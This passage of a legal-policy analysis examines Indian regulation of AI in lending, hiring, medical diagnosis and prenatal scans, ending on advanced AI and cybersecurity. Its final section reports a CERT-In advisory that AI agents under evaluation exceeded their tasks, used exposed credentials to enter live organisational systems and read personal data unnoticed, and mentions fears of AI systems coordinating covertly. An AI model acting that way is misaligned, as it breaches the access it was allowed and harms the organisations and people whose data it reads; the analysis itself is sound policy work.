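The regulators reply that someone they license always remains responsible. *RBI Governor on AI Adoption* (Raj, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, told bankers that the bank, not the algorithm, is responsible for the bank's decisions. Eight days later, Pandey made the same point about SEBI's firms, according to IANS's *AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools* (2026). This is good for customers, who need someone within reach to complain to, and it gives firms a reason to choose their vendors carefully.

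This approach is weaker when many firms depend on the same vendor. If twenty lenders use one model and the vendor updates it, all twenty could start making the same mistake at once, even if each had tested the old version properly. The draft asks lenders to consider their dependence on a small number of providers, but no single lender can tell how many of its competitors use the same one. The FREE-AI committee proposed a sector-wide record of AI systems, which would let the RBI see how many lenders share a provider.

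C.S. Setty, chairman of the State Bank of India, the country's largest bank, warned in November that AI errors could cascade through financial institutions, according to Business Standard's *AI errors could pose cascading risks to financial institutions* (2026). He called for defined permissions, transaction limits, audit trails and human oversight. These measures would contain the damage inside each bank but would not give the RBI any power over the vendor. The European Union lets its financial regulators directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical, and India could do the same by amending its financial statutes.

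Under a framework SEBI announced in February 2025, companies that offer trading algorithms to ordinary investors must register with the stock exchanges. If an algorithm's logic is hidden from the investor, its provider must also register with SEBI as a research analyst.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to regulate under existing securities rules. A person can ask one which shares to buy and get a confident answer, even if the company that runs it has never registered with SEBI. Regulation 16C doesn't apply to such a company because it covers only those whom SEBI regulates. SEBI can act against unregistered advisers, but it is unclear whether a monthly fee for a chatbot counts as payment for investment advice.

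### Products that cross sectors

Suppose the tailor gets her loan from another bank, and the same app sells her an insurance policy to cover the repayments and later recommends a mutual fund. All three products use the same risk profile, which records her income as Rs 60,000 a month when she earns Rs 16,000.

The error in her profile affected three products, each with a different regulator. For the fund, SEBI's regulation makes the firm solely responsible for the output. For the loan, the RBI's guidance makes the bank accountable, and binding rules support that guidance on some points. For the insurance, she must rely on IRDAI's general rules on selling suitable policies. She would also have to use three complaints systems, and no one handling her complaints could order the app's company to correct the profile for all three products.

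Some of the differences are justified, because a refused loan, a bad trade and a rejected hospital bill cause different kinds of harm, and each regulator knows its own industry. The regulators also worry about discouraging useful systems. Malhotra argued in August that AI can approve loans humans would have turned down, as TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans* reported. Getting a loan could matter more to a tailor with a steady income and no credit history than a right to an explanation.

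But this does not justify requiring banks to give customers an explanation while exempting non-bank lenders, or setting responsibility for a purchased model by regulation in one sector and by guidance in another. The three regulators already meet in the Financial Stability and Development Council, chaired by the finance minister. They have also worked together on account aggregators, the licensed companies that move people's financial data between institutions with their consent. They could agree on a common minimum standard for AI, covering who is responsible, what reasons a customer gets and when a firm must report a failure. Each could then issue it under its own statute.

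## Hiring tools that discriminate

No Indian regulator supervises private hiring as a whole, so an employer with a biased recruitment tool faces no equivalent of the RBI inspectors that a bank with a biased lending model has to worry about. There is also no regulator to make the Guidelines' voluntary measures binding on recruiters.

Employers use these tools to rank CVs, score recorded interviews and decide which applicants a human recruiter will see. MeitY's committee gave the use of "inaccurate data" in decisions about future employment as an example of bias. The example is slightly misleading, since accurate data can do the same harm. A tool trained on a company's past decisions learns the preferences of the people who made them. Thorat and Attewell (2007), in *The Legacy of Social Exclusion*, sent 4,808 applications to private employers in India. The odds of a positive reply were about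 a third lower for applicants with Dalit surnames (from castes once treated as untouchable), and about two-thirds lower for those with Muslim names, than for equally qualified applicants with high-caste Hindu names.

As in lending, deleting the caste or religion field would not solve this, because a surname often reveals both.

### Tests of AI models in Indian settings

In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) asked several freely downloadable language models whether to interview a man or an equally qualified woman for each of 332,044 jobs advertised on the Indian government's job portal. Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid work, but the results varied widely. Ministral chose the woman 1.4% of the time and Gemma 87.3%. An employer could therefore greatly change women's chances by switching models, probably without noticing. The test forced a choice between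 two people and used no real CVs, so these figures don't predict what a commercial screening tool would do.

The evidence on caste is less directly about hiring. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on scenarios built from 20,000 templates and covering 85 Indian castes, religions, regions and tribes. It found strong bias against marginalised groups, even when the models had to explain their choices. Christopher (2025) reported a simpler test in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias*. GPT-5 chose the stereotypical caste to fill the blank in 80 of 105 sentences. The older GPT-4o did better in this respect, refusing to complete 42% of the sentences.

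Developers have since replaced all these models, and the tests asked them to complete sentences, not screen job applicants. The results are a good reason to test recruitment tools for caste bias, but they do not show how much of it Indian applicants face. Nobody appears to have published an audit of caste bias in a tool that Indian employers use.

### An invented example

Suppose a private company in Pune receives 200 applications for accounting jobs. Its screening tool passes 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another. The second group's pass rate is 60% of the first's, well below the 80% warning threshold in a long-standing American rule of thumb. If the tool were equally likely to pass applicants from either group, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

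The gap alone doesn't prove discrimination, because the first group might have had more qualified accountants. But suppose 60 people in each group have the required qualification, and the tool passes 45 of those in the first group and 27 of those in the second. Then the qualification doesn't explain the gap, and the company would need another reason.

A rejected applicant sees none of this, only an email saying that the company has chosen other candidates. To build a case, she would have to find out that software screened her out, how it treated the other 199 people, which groups they belonged to, and what in her application lowered her score. She would then have to prove different things depending on which group she belongs to.

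### What the four statutes cover

| Statute | Whom it protects | Does it bind private employers? | Does it cover recruitment? | Does it reach unintended bias? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016 | People with long-term impairments | Probably, through a general ban; the specific ban on job discrimination binds only government bodies | Not by name, but the general ban is wide enough | Yes, unless the employer can justify the effect |
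| Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, 2019 | Transgender people, more narrowly defined since May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Code on Wages, 2019 | Women and men | Yes | Yes, for the same or similar work | Unclear |
| Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989 | Members of officially listed castes and tribes | Yes, if the offender is from outside those groups | Probably | Very unlikely |

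**Disability.** If the tool marks down slow speakers in recorded interviews, an applicant with a speech impairment has the strongest claim in these examples. *The Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016* (Parliament of India, 2016) defines discrimination by its "purpose or effect", so she need not show that anyone meant to exclude her. It also treats refusing reasonable adjustments as discrimination. The company can defend itself by showing that the scoring was a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim, which might work for a call-centre job but probably not for an accounting job.

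Rules made under the Act in 2017 also require a private employer with at least 20 staff to act on a complaint of disability discrimination or explain in writing why its conduct was proportionate. None of the other three statutes gives a rejected applicant anything as useful. The better reading of the Act is that it covers private employers, because the general ban on discrimination in section 3 is not limited to government establishments. The company might argue that Parliament meant to spare private employers, since section 20, the specific ban on discrimination in employment, names only those establishments. Even if the Act applies, the fine for a first breach is at most Rs 10,000, and the disability commissioners can demand documents but can only recommend a remedy.

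**Gender identity.** *The Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, 2019* (Parliament of India, 2019) forbids any company to discriminate in recruitment and requires each one to appoint a complaint officer. It doesn't define discrimination, so a court could read it to include unintended effects. Proof is the harder problem, because a company will rarely have 100 transgender applicants for one job, and if it has three and rejects them all, the pass rate proves almost nothing. An applicant would get better evidence by submitting two CVs that differ only in the details revealing gender identity.

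The Act's list of offences doesn't include refusing to hire someone, although a prosecutor might try to stretch "economic abuse" to cover it. The Supreme Court has since provided some of the missing protection. In *Jane Kaushik v. Union of India*, decided on 17 October 2025, a school had denied a qualified transgender teacher a job (Verma 2026, *Transgender Rights in Employment after Jane Kaushik v. Union of India*). The court ordered a private employer to pay her compensation and later dismissed the government's request for a review (Law and Other Things, *Equity and Dignity at Work*). The court also set up a committee to write an equal opportunity policy, which will be binding until the government adopts its own (Supreme Court Observer, *Rights of Transgender Persons After NALSA*).

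Parliament then reduced the number of people the Act protects. The original definition covered anyone whose gender did not match the one assigned at birth, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Amendment Bill, 2026* (2026). Since 25 May 2026, the definition has covered named communities such as hijras, people with intersex variations, and people forced into a transgender identity. It expressly excludes "self-perceived sexual identities". A transgender woman who belongs to none of these categories may no longer have a claim under the Act if a hiring tool discriminates against her.

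*The Code on Wages, 2019* (Parliament of India, 2019) bars employers from discriminating "on the ground of sex" when they recruit for the same or similar work. That provision came into force on 21 November 2025, sixteen days after the Guidelines cited the Code as existing law. Before then, the Equal Remuneration Act, 1976 protected women with a similar ban. The Code repealed that Act, as WageIndicator's *Fair Treatment* notes.

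If the tool marks down career breaks, it may reject many more women than men without using an applicant's sex. A woman would have to persuade a court that this still counts as discrimination on the ground of sex, and her case may not reach court. Only the government, an inspector, a registered trade union or an "employee" can start a prosecution, and the Code defines an employee as someone already employed on wages. A rejected applicant must therefore persuade an inspector or a union to take up her case. For a first violation, the inspector must give the company a chance to comply before prosecuting, and the maximum fine is Rs 20,000.

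**Caste and tribe.** The fourth statute, *The Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989* (Parliament of India, 1989), is an odd fit for biased software because it mostly punishes violence, humiliation and the theft of land. But either of two clauses might apply to a manager who tells the software company to filter out Dalit surnames. One makes it a crime to obstruct a member of these groups "in any manner" from employment in a job open to others. The other covers economic boycotts, which include denying someone contractual opportunities.

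Neither is likely to fit our example, in which nobody gave such an instruction. The offences carry six months to five years in prison, and criminal courts normally require a guilty mind before jailing anyone. The prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person obstructed the applicant, but the recruiter may never have seen her name. The Act presumes that the accused knew the victim's caste only if the accused personally knew her or her family. One advantage of a criminal case is that the police can seize the tool's records.

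The committee left out a law that might serve a Dalit applicant better. *The Protection of Civil Rights Act, 1955* (Parliament of India, 1955) punishes discrimination in employment on the ground of "untouchability". When the victim belongs to a Scheduled Caste, the court must presume that ground unless the accused disproves it. The company would then have to explain the rejection, though it could still answer that the tool never received her caste. The penalty for a first offence is one to six months in prison and a fine of up to Rs 500, and the applicant receives nothing.

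### Grounds with no general remedy

If the 30 successful applicants in the second group had been Muslims, the numbers would be just as bad, but none of the four statutes would apply. The statutes also don't cover discrimination by age, language, home state or sexual orientation. Caste protection leaves out the Other Backward Classes, a large official category of disadvantaged castes. It also leaves out Dalits who are Christian or Muslim, because the government's list of Scheduled Castes includes only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists.

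The Constitution forbids discrimination by religion and caste, but its equality guarantees chiefly bind the state. The legal research group CLPR (2025) explains that the constitutional quotas for Scheduled Castes and Tribes likewise concern public jobs and educational institutions. If a government department had used the tool, a rejected Muslim applicant could have challenged it in a High Court. She might not have needed to prove intent, because in *Nitisha v. Union of India* (2021) the Supreme Court held that apparently neutral army rules discriminated indirectly against women officers. *Jane Kaushik* shows that the Supreme Court will sometimes make a private employer pay compensation, but that decision built on an Act on transgender rights, and no such Act covers religion in private hiring.

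State laws fill few of these gaps. Maharashtra bars shops and commercial establishments from discriminating against women in recruitment, but WageIndicator lists no comparable state provision for Andhra Pradesh.

AK & Partners are more optimistic about ordinary negligence law. They argue that an employer could not excuse a discriminatory recruitment model by saying that it meant no harm or could not understand the software. They expect courts to ask whether the employer had audited for bias, kept people involved and monitored the results. This standard is sensible, but it is only the firm's prediction of what judges will do. An applicant would first have to show that a private employer owes her a duty to screen fairly, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to award negligence damages for a purely financial loss such as a missed salary.

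### Nobody has to look

None of the four statutes requires an employer to tell applicants that software screened them, test the software for bias or publish pass rates. The DPDP Act has no separate rules on automated decisions either. A court can order a company to produce documents, but usually only after the applicant has filed a case with enough facts to avoid dismissal, and she needs the pass rates to do that.

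The company itself may not know them, because many private employers don't record caste or religion and the vendor may never have checked. An employer that tests its tool and finds a gap of 50 to 30 has created the best evidence against itself, so a cautious lawyer might advise against testing.

The main weakness of the committee's preference for voluntary measures is that the employers most likely to volunteer for fairness testing are those that expect a good result. The committee wanted developers to test systems for fairness, including towards marginalised communities, and pointed to the voluntary fairness standard for telecoms. Its reasons have some merit, since small companies cannot afford elaborate audits. Experts also disagree about which measure of fairness to use, so a rigid rule could lock in a poor test.

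Supporters of compulsory audits want an AI law to make every employer or vendor check its hiring tools for discrimination. New York City has required annual bias audits of many hiring tools since 2023, with published pass rates by sex and race. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, examined 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers could decide for themselves whether their tools fell under the law, so a missing report did not prove a violation. An Indian rule would need a clear definition of the tools it covers and an authority that receives every report.

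It would also need a way to test for caste discrimination without building a database of everyone's caste. An auditor could do this fairly cheaply with matched applications, submitting pairs of CVs that are identical except for a surname or another sign of caste or religion and comparing the scores. The vendor could pay for one test and share the results with all its customers, though an employer that retrains the tool on its own records should have to repeat the test.

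Others think India needs a general equality law. Shashi Tharoor, an opposition MP, introduced an Anti-Discrimination and Equality Bill in 2017 that would have covered private employers and indirect discrimination, but it lapsed. The argument for such a law is strong, because an audit showing that a tool unfairly rejects Muslims would currently embarrass a private employer but give the applicants no legal claim. An equality law would also cover discrimination by human recruiters. Employers would object to the litigation and to having less freedom in choosing staff, and a law on religion and caste in private jobs would be far harder to pass than a technical rule on audits.

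An equality law is the more important reform, but it would do little about hiring software if applicants still had to find the evidence themselves. The law should require employers to disclose their tools' pass rates on request, and to justify a tool once an applicant shows a substantial gap in those rates. Parliament could start on audits before passing such a law by amending the Code on Wages to require tests for sex bias and let rejected applicants complain. This would at least give women a usable remedy.

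## Medical AI and who pays for its errors

A patient harmed by medical AI is better placed to seek compensation than a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool. Indian courts have awarded compensation for medical negligence for decades, and consumer law gives paying patients a cheaper alternative to a civil suit. The main uncertainty is who should pay when a hospital, a software vendor and a model developer all contributed to the same mistake.

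Suppose a bus driver in Nagpur pays a private hospital for a chest CT scan. The hospital rents image-reading software from an Indian vendor, which built it on a foreign company's model. The software marks the scan as clear, and a radiologist with a long queue signs the report. Fourteen months later, another hospital finds lung cancer that has spread, and its doctors can see the tumour on the old scan.

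| Possible defendant | Main claim | What the driver must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Negligence | A competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, and earlier treatment would have helped | The tumour may have been hard to see |
| Hospital | Deficient service; breach of contract | The same, or that the hospital used the software carelessly | Few, if he paid for the scan |
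| Vendor | Product liability; misleading claims | The software was defective and the defect harmed him | Software may not be a "product"; the vendor holds the test results |
| Foreign developer | Product liability | The underlying model was defective | Tracing the error to the model and enforcing an order abroad |

### The radiologist and the hospital

In *Jacob Mathew v. State of Punjab* (2005), the Supreme Court asked whether the doctor had shown the skill of an ordinary competent member of the profession. A doctor who misses an AI tool's mistake is therefore not negligent just because a better doctor would have caught it. If the software overlooked a tumour on a scan, its opacity hardly matters to this test, because the scan still exists. Another radiologist can examine it without knowing what happened next and testify whether the tumour was plain to see.

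The radiologist might reply that many colleagues rely on the same software. Indian courts give weight to accepted professional practice, so this defence will probably get stronger as the tools spread. The driver may find causation even harder to prove. If the cancer had already spread by the time of the first scan, the mistake may have made little difference to his outcome.

He would do best to claim against the hospital under the *Consumer Protection Act, 2019* (Parliament of India, 2019), which lets consumers bring complaints to special commissions. The Act defines a deficient service as one that falls short of what the law or a contract requires, expressly including negligence and the deliberate withholding of relevant information. If the hospital promised that a specialist would read every scan but let software clear most of them, he could also base his claim on that broken promise.

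The Consumer Protection Act, 2019 does not mention health care in its list of services. But the list is open-ended, and in 2021 the Bombay High Court rejected the argument that the omission put doctors outside the Act. In *Savita Garg v. National Heart Institute* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a hospital is liable for the negligence of its doctors, including visiting ones, and that once a patient has made out an initial case, the hospital must show that it took proper care.

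The Act excludes free services. Under *Indian Medical Association v. V.P. Shantha* (1995), it does not apply to hospitals that treat everyone free, though it covers non-paying patients at hospitals that charge others. If the driver had gone to a public hospital that charges nobody, he would have to bring an ordinary negligence suit, which is usually slower. Poorer patients are therefore the most likely to lose the easier remedy.

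A complaint must normally reach the commission within two years. In *V.N. Shrikhande v. Anita Sena Fernandes* (2011), the Supreme Court counted this period from the date of discovery for harm that a patient could not have noticed at once. A missed tumour is a fairly clear example of such harm. A commission can also accept a late complaint for good reason.

### Contracts between the companies

The driver's contract with the hospital adds little, because a hospital normally promises reasonable care, not a correct diagnosis. He has no contract with the vendor or the developer, and Indian law does not usually let an outsider sue on a contract between two companies.

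Those contracts still determine who bears the final cost. Suppose a commission awards him Rs 4 million, and the vendor's contract caps its liability to the hospital at one year's fees, Rs 600,000. The hospital would pay the other Rs 3.4 million even if the software alone caused the error. AK & Partners expect courts to test such clauses against what a vendor promised in its marketing and tender documents. That would help a hospital that bought the software because of an accuracy claim, but a court might still enforce a cap that two businesses had agreed to.

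### Suing the vendor for a defective product

The Act's product liability chapter has been in force since 20 July 2020, according to TaxGuru. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective design, a manufacturing fault, a broken express warranty or inadequate warnings. The driver does not always have to show carelessness. If the vendor expressly warranted that its software worked with every make of scanner, and it did not work with this one, the vendor cannot defend itself by showing that it honestly believed the warranty.

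The driver must first show that the software is a product. Parliament defined a product as an article, goods, substance or raw material that may be in "gaseous, liquid, or solid state". Software rented over the internet is not obviously any of these. In *Tata Consultancy Services v. State of Andhra Pradesh* (2004), the Supreme Court treated off-the-shelf software as goods, but that was a tax case about copies sold on physical media. The driver would have a much easier argument if the software had come built into the scanner.

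The vendor could also argue that the driver was not its consumer, because the hospital rented the software for business use. The better answer is that he was a consumer of the hospital's service, and the Act makes manufacturers responsible for harm that a defective product causes "to a consumer". A short amendment that names software, and anyone a professional uses it on, would settle both points.

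Proving the defect is harder, because one missed tumour proves very little. Software designed to find 95 of every 100 tumours will miss five even when it works as intended. To show that the real rate was lower, or that the software did worse on scans from this hospital's machine, the driver would need results from hundreds of other patients, which the hospital and the vendor hold. State and national commissions can call in an expert when a case affects consumers widely, but that provision does not cover the district commissions, where smaller claims begin.

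The driver also cannot rely much on the lack of a warning. A manufacturer is not liable for failing to warn him if the law allows only experts to use or supervise the product and the manufacturer took reasonable steps to warn those experts. A vendor that told the hospital its software was weak at detecting small tumours might qualify for this exception, even though the driver never heard of the problem.

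The Act also excludes "commercial or economic loss" from the harm that product liability covers. The vendor may argue that this rules out the driver's lost wages. The driver can reply that the definition includes other losses resulting from an injury, but a claim against the hospital for deficient service would avoid this dispute.

### The foreign developer

A company that makes part of a product can count as a manufacturer, so the model's developer may be liable too. But the error might have come from the model, from the vendor's changes to it, or from the hospital's settings, and the driver would need an expert with access to all three to find out which. Even if he won, he would probably have to ask a foreign court to enforce the order.

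Section 86 deals with part of this problem. If the manufacturer is unknown, is not subject to Indian law or cannot be made to comply with an Indian order, whoever sold the product is liable instead. An importer in India therefore cannot avoid a claim just by telling the patient to sue a manufacturer in California. The driver may not need section 86, because a vendor that designs the finished software or puts its own brand on it is itself a manufacturer. The vendor can then make a claim against the developer, although a developer that released its model for free will almost certainly have disclaimed liability in the licence.

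The hospital would not be liable as a seller under section 86, because the Act excludes professionals who mainly provide skill or opinion and use a product only incidentally. A radiology department fits that description well.

### Misleading claims about accuracy

The Guidelines cited the Consumer Protection Act for false advertising claims. If the hospital advertises on posters that its AI "never misses a cancer", the driver can complain of an unfair trade practice. A company that publicly guarantees a product's performance must base the guarantee on an adequate test and must prove that it did. This requirement solves the problem of hidden test results better than anything in the product liability chapter.

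It is less useful against the vendor if the accuracy claim appeared only in a private sales presentation. The driver must also connect the claim to his injury, for example by showing that he chose this hospital because of the poster.

A manufacturer or service provider whose false or misleading advertisement harms consumers' interests faces up to two years in prison and a fine of up to Rs 1 million for a first offence. Only the Central Consumer Protection Authority or its authorised officers can start that prosecution, and the fine would not compensate the driver.

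### Whether liability follows control

In February 2026, AK & Partners argued that these areas of law all base liability on control, not on who wrote the technology. They expected courts to hold responsible the party that brought AI into a decision and presented itself as answerable for the result. In the driver's case, that party is the hospital.

The firm's prediction seems right for hospitals, and *Savita Garg* supports it. Patients choose a hospital but not the AI it uses, and the hospital can require a person to look at every scan. But the firm cites no decided case for the principle. To support its statement that courts will treat AI failures as negligent deployment, it cites in a footnote section 73 of the Indian Contract Act, which covers damages for breach of contract.

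The principle fits the product liability chapter badly. That chapter places liability on companies that design, make, brand, import or sell a product, and largely spares the professional who uses it, so it matters a good deal who made the product. It is also harder to tell who has control than the firm implies. If the vendor updates the software and the hospital cannot inspect or refuse the update, the vendor controls the software that went wrong.

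Other lawyers writing that year put much more weight on the manufacturer. National Law Review's *From Code to Compliance* (2026), an analysis of the drug regulator's guidance on software, stresses that a manufacturer must validate its product, monitor its performance after sale and correct faults. The two analyses do not strictly conflict, because one concerns compensation and the other licensing. Together they suggest a sensible arrangement in which the hospital compensates the patient, then recovers the money from the vendor if the software was at fault. Existing law allows this unless the contract between the hospital and vendor prevents it.

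### What graded liability would change

MeitY's committee proposed graded liability, under which a developer that published honest test results would probably pay less than a vendor that hid bad ones. This seems fair to both companies, but the committee did not explain how it would affect the injured person.

Suppose a commission finds the hospital 30% responsible for the driver's Rs 4 million loss, the vendor 30% and the foreign developer 40%. If each owes only its own share and the developer never pays, the driver is left with Rs 1.6 million of the loss. Courts can currently avoid this result. In *Khenyei v. New India Assurance* (2015), a road accident case, the Supreme Court held that a person injured by the combined negligence of several parties may recover the full amount from any one of them. A graded system that replaced this rule would make injured patients worse off.

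The committee also left open who pays when everyone took reasonable care and the software still missed the tumour. It accepted that AI systems can cause harm despite precautions, and noted the RBI committee's tolerant stance towards first errors. But if reasonable care is a complete defence, the patient bears the loss. Parliament has moved away from allowing that defence for some defective products, so the grading of liability should apply between the companies without reducing the patient's claim.

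The committee gave transparency reports, audits and complaints procedures as examples of proportionate responsibility. These duties are useful, but none of them provides compensation. The committee did not set levels of risk, say who would assess them, or decide whether insurance should be compulsory.

It is unclear whether officials have drafted the liability regime that the action plan promised for the short term. The delayed consultation paper on an AI law would be a natural place for it.

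### Licensing before a hospital can use the software

The strongest protection is licensing, which comes before any patient is hurt. The Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), India's drug regulator, licenses medical devices under the Drugs and Cosmetics Act, 1940 and the Medical Devices Rules, 2017. Software counts as a device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosis.

Gopal's *AI health software now mandates government licence and clinical trials* (2026) reported in January that India had formally brought AI diagnostic tools under these rules. The same month, Court Kutchehry's *India Regulates AI Cancer Detection Tools* (2026) reported that cancer-detection software was in Class C, the second-highest of four risk classes. The change was probably smaller than the coverage suggested, because the legal definition already included software. CDSCO published draft guidance in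 October 2025 (Taylor, 2025, *Asia-Pacific Roundup*) and issued the final version on 21 July 2026.

In the *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (CDSCO, 2026), the regulator says the text reflects current practice and does not introduce a new control. The cover carries a warning that readers should not use the document for legal or professional purposes, although it was written for licence applicants. The binding duties are in the Act and the rules.

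The software's class depends on how serious the illness is and how much the doctor relies on the output. For a critical illness, software that makes the diagnosis is in Class D, software that helps a doctor make it is in Class C, and software that only supplies background information is in Class B. The manufacturer's statement of intended use largely determines the class, although CDSCO confirms it. A vendor therefore has a reason to call its product an "aid", which can put it in a lower class and also helps the vendor blame the radiologist for an error later. CDSCO asks manufacturers to state how far responsibility for clinical decisions stays with health professionals.

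Other parts of the guidance deal directly with what might have gone wrong in Nagpur:

- Applicants must disclose who and where their training and test data came from, and justify using a model trained abroad on Indian patients.
- They must show how the software performs across groups of patients relevant to India.
- After sale, they should watch for bias and for "drift", a decline in accuracy as patients or equipment change.
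- A licence holder must report a suspected unexpected serious adverse event within 15 days of learning of it.
- A change that affects the software's intended use or safety needs approval, while a routine bug fix needs only a notification.

The reporting duty is hard to apply when AI misses a tumour. A broken pacemaker is obvious, but nobody knows a scan was wrongly marked clear until the patient falls ill, perhaps at a different hospital whose staff have never heard of the vendor. Hospitals could find many such errors by having a radiologist recheck a random sample of "clear" scans each month.

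Licensing can help the driver's claim indirectly. An imported device needs a licence and an authorised agent, so a patient has a company in India to pursue. If the vendor had no licence, the driver could argue that its product fell below a standard required by law. If the vendor did have one, it could not use the licence as a defence under the Consumer Protection Act.

But the device rules do not give patients a right to compensation. After faulty Johnson & Johnson hip implants injured Indian patients, the government had to approve a special compensation formula in 2018. Whether the rules apply also depends on the use the manufacturer intended. If a doctor pastes a scan into a general-purpose chatbot that its developer does not offer for medical use, the chatbot is probably not a medical device, and the patient is left with a claim against the doctor and hospital.

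The Indian Council of Medical Research, the government's medical research body, published ethics guidelines on AI in health care in 2023. According to MeitY's committee, the guidelines call for bias audits, independent ethics review, human oversight and a clear division of responsibility between developers and health providers. Ignoring them is not in itself illegal, but a patient could cite them in court as evidence of what a careful hospital does. CDSCO's guidance also refers readers to them.

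### Software that could reveal a foetus's sex

The committee's example of a gap in medical law is AI that reveals a foetus's sex from a scan, which concerns sex selection rather than missed diagnoses. The *Pre-Conception & Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act, 1994* (Parliament of India, 1994) prohibits sex selection, and Parliament passed an amendment widening the Act in 2002.

The Act's wording is strong inside a clinic. It forbids anyone to tell a pregnant woman, her relatives or anyone else the sex of the foetus "by words, signs or in any other manner", so a sonographer who turns the screen round to show the software's answer has clearly broken the rule. A clinic must register if it has any technology capable of determining sex, even if that technology is software and not an ultrasound machine. A doctor or clinic employee who breaks the Act faces up to three years in prison for a first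 offence.

These clinics already use AI for other purposes. South First's *When ultrasounds go 8K* describes software that sharpens blurred foetal scans into portraits for parents. Mohammed Zeeshan Ali, a radiologist, told the outlet that this was legal as long as the scan did not focus on the genital area. That is a sensible working rule, but legality under the Act depends on the purpose of the test and on whether anyone communicates the sex.

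The Act is much weaker outside the clinic. Suppose a woman has a lawful ultrasound, and her husband photographs the image and uploads it to an AI app at home. Parliament defined a pre-natal test as ultrasonography or the analysis of samples such as blood, tissue and amniotic fluid, and did not mention analysing an existing image. A prosecutor could argue that the broader term "pre-natal diagnostic techniques" covers it, but a criminal court may hesitate to interpret the term that broadly.

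Even if the prosecutor won that point, the main penalties apply to medical staff, clinic owners and people who seek help from them. The husband sought help from none of them, so he might face only the general penalty of up to three months in prison or a fine of up to Rs 1,000. The company behind the app may have communicated the foetus's sex, but it could argue that it did not know what the image was for. The Act also has no provision like the IT Act's for offences committed outside India, which matters if the company is abroad.

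The restriction on sales has a similar problem. Nobody may sell an ultrasound machine, or "any other equipment" that can detect a fetus's sex, to an unregistered person. But it is doubtful whether a model file counts as equipment, and a developer that gives the file away has not sold it.

Advertising is the exception because the Act's ban covers any person and any means, including the internet. A developer therefore could not lawfully promote its app in India as a way to learn a baby's sex. In *Sabu Mathew George v. Union of India* (2017), the Supreme Court applied the ban to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo and required them to remove offending material. Courts have thus been willing to apply the Act to technology companies, at least where its wording clearly covers them.

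They also still regard it as important. In *Dr. Ramesh v. State of Maharashtra* (2026), the Supreme Court considered a doctor's challenge to a prosecution under the Act. *Beyond Compliance* (Shankar, 2026) describes the judgment as a reminder that the social conditions behind the law still exist.

It is unclear whether the government has carried out the review the committee requested. A health ministry notification of 16 January 2026 concerned the Act's Central Supervisory Board and did not change the law on scans. That board is already responsible for recommending amendments and must meet at least every six months, so a review would not require a new body.

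Some of the pressure for reform is to relax the Act. Vajiram & Ravi's *PCPNDT Act Reform* summarises a proposal to let health workers screen women for breast cancer in their communities using portable ultrasound with AI, which the Act's controls on ultrasound machines make difficult. In a small pilot, the AI flagged every confirmed cancer. The proposal covers only a type of probe that cannot show a foetus's sex. Parliament could exempt those probes. The same amendment could bring the analysis of existing images within the Act and require developers of pregnancy-scan software to block it from reporting sex.

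## Advanced AI models, cyberattacks and the bodies meant to coordinate

India's drug regulator can license diagnostic software because the manufacturer declares a medical use. A general-purpose AI model that can find security flaws in banking software and power grids has no single use, and no Indian regulator licenses it. No regulator supervises AI agents as such either, although some agents have already entered Indian computers without being instructed to.

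MeitY's Guidelines list AI-driven disinformation, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons among the threats to national security. Its committee also warned about loss of control, because AI systems can develop in ways that are hard to predict and advanced systems might coordinate with each other through covert protocols. The committee wanted people to be able to override AI at critical decisions, and it wanted automatic circuit breakers for systems too fast for human review. Critical sectors would also need regular testing and audit trails.

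The committee was unusually firm in recommending that the government "require human oversight" in sensitive sectors, but it named no law that could impose the requirement. Annexure 4, its table of harms, also omits loss of control and national security. The IT Act already covers hacking, so for cyberattacks this is mainly an omission from the table, but the law itself has a gap on loss of control.

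### Agents that entered Indian systems

On 15 October 2026 CERT-In, the national cyber agency, issued a warning rated "critical", listed among its *Advisories*. Several AI developers had told the agency that, during evaluation, their models had gone beyond their assigned tasks and entered the live systems of Indian organisations. The models used login details that the organisations had left exposed, for example in public code repositories, and read business records that included personal data. None of the organisations had noticed the intrusions, as The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) also reported.

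The same warning described criminals who used freely available hacking agents to attack Indian targets for money. These tools cut the time between the break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours. Victims who only partly repaired their systems suffered a larger attack within days.

If one of the developers' agents read the customer records of a company in Chennai, the IT Act would apply to the developer testing that agent, according to the table.

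| Section | What it covers | Maximum consequence | Is the developer liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Accessing a computer or copying its data without the owner's permission | Compensation for the person affected | Probably |
| 66 | Doing so dishonestly or fraudulently | 3 years in prison, a fine of Rs 500,000, or both | No, if it did not intend the intrusion |
| 66F | Cyberterrorism, such as unauthorised access meant to threaten India's security and likely to disrupt essential services | Life in prison | No |
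| 70 | Accessing, or trying to access, a system the government has declared "protected" | 10 years in prison and a fine | Unclear; the section mentions no intent, but courts usually require it for serious crimes |

The law is perfectly adequate against the criminals because, as with cloned-voice fraud, the offence does not depend on the tool.

It is much weaker against the developer, which wanted the agent to stay within its test. The Chennai company's best claim is under section 43, which does not require intent. The agent is not a person, but the developer started it, so the company can fairly argue that the developer gained access through it. The company would still have to prove a loss, which is hard if the agent only read the records. Carelessly letting an AI agent access other people's computers is not an offence.

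### Duties on the organisations attacked

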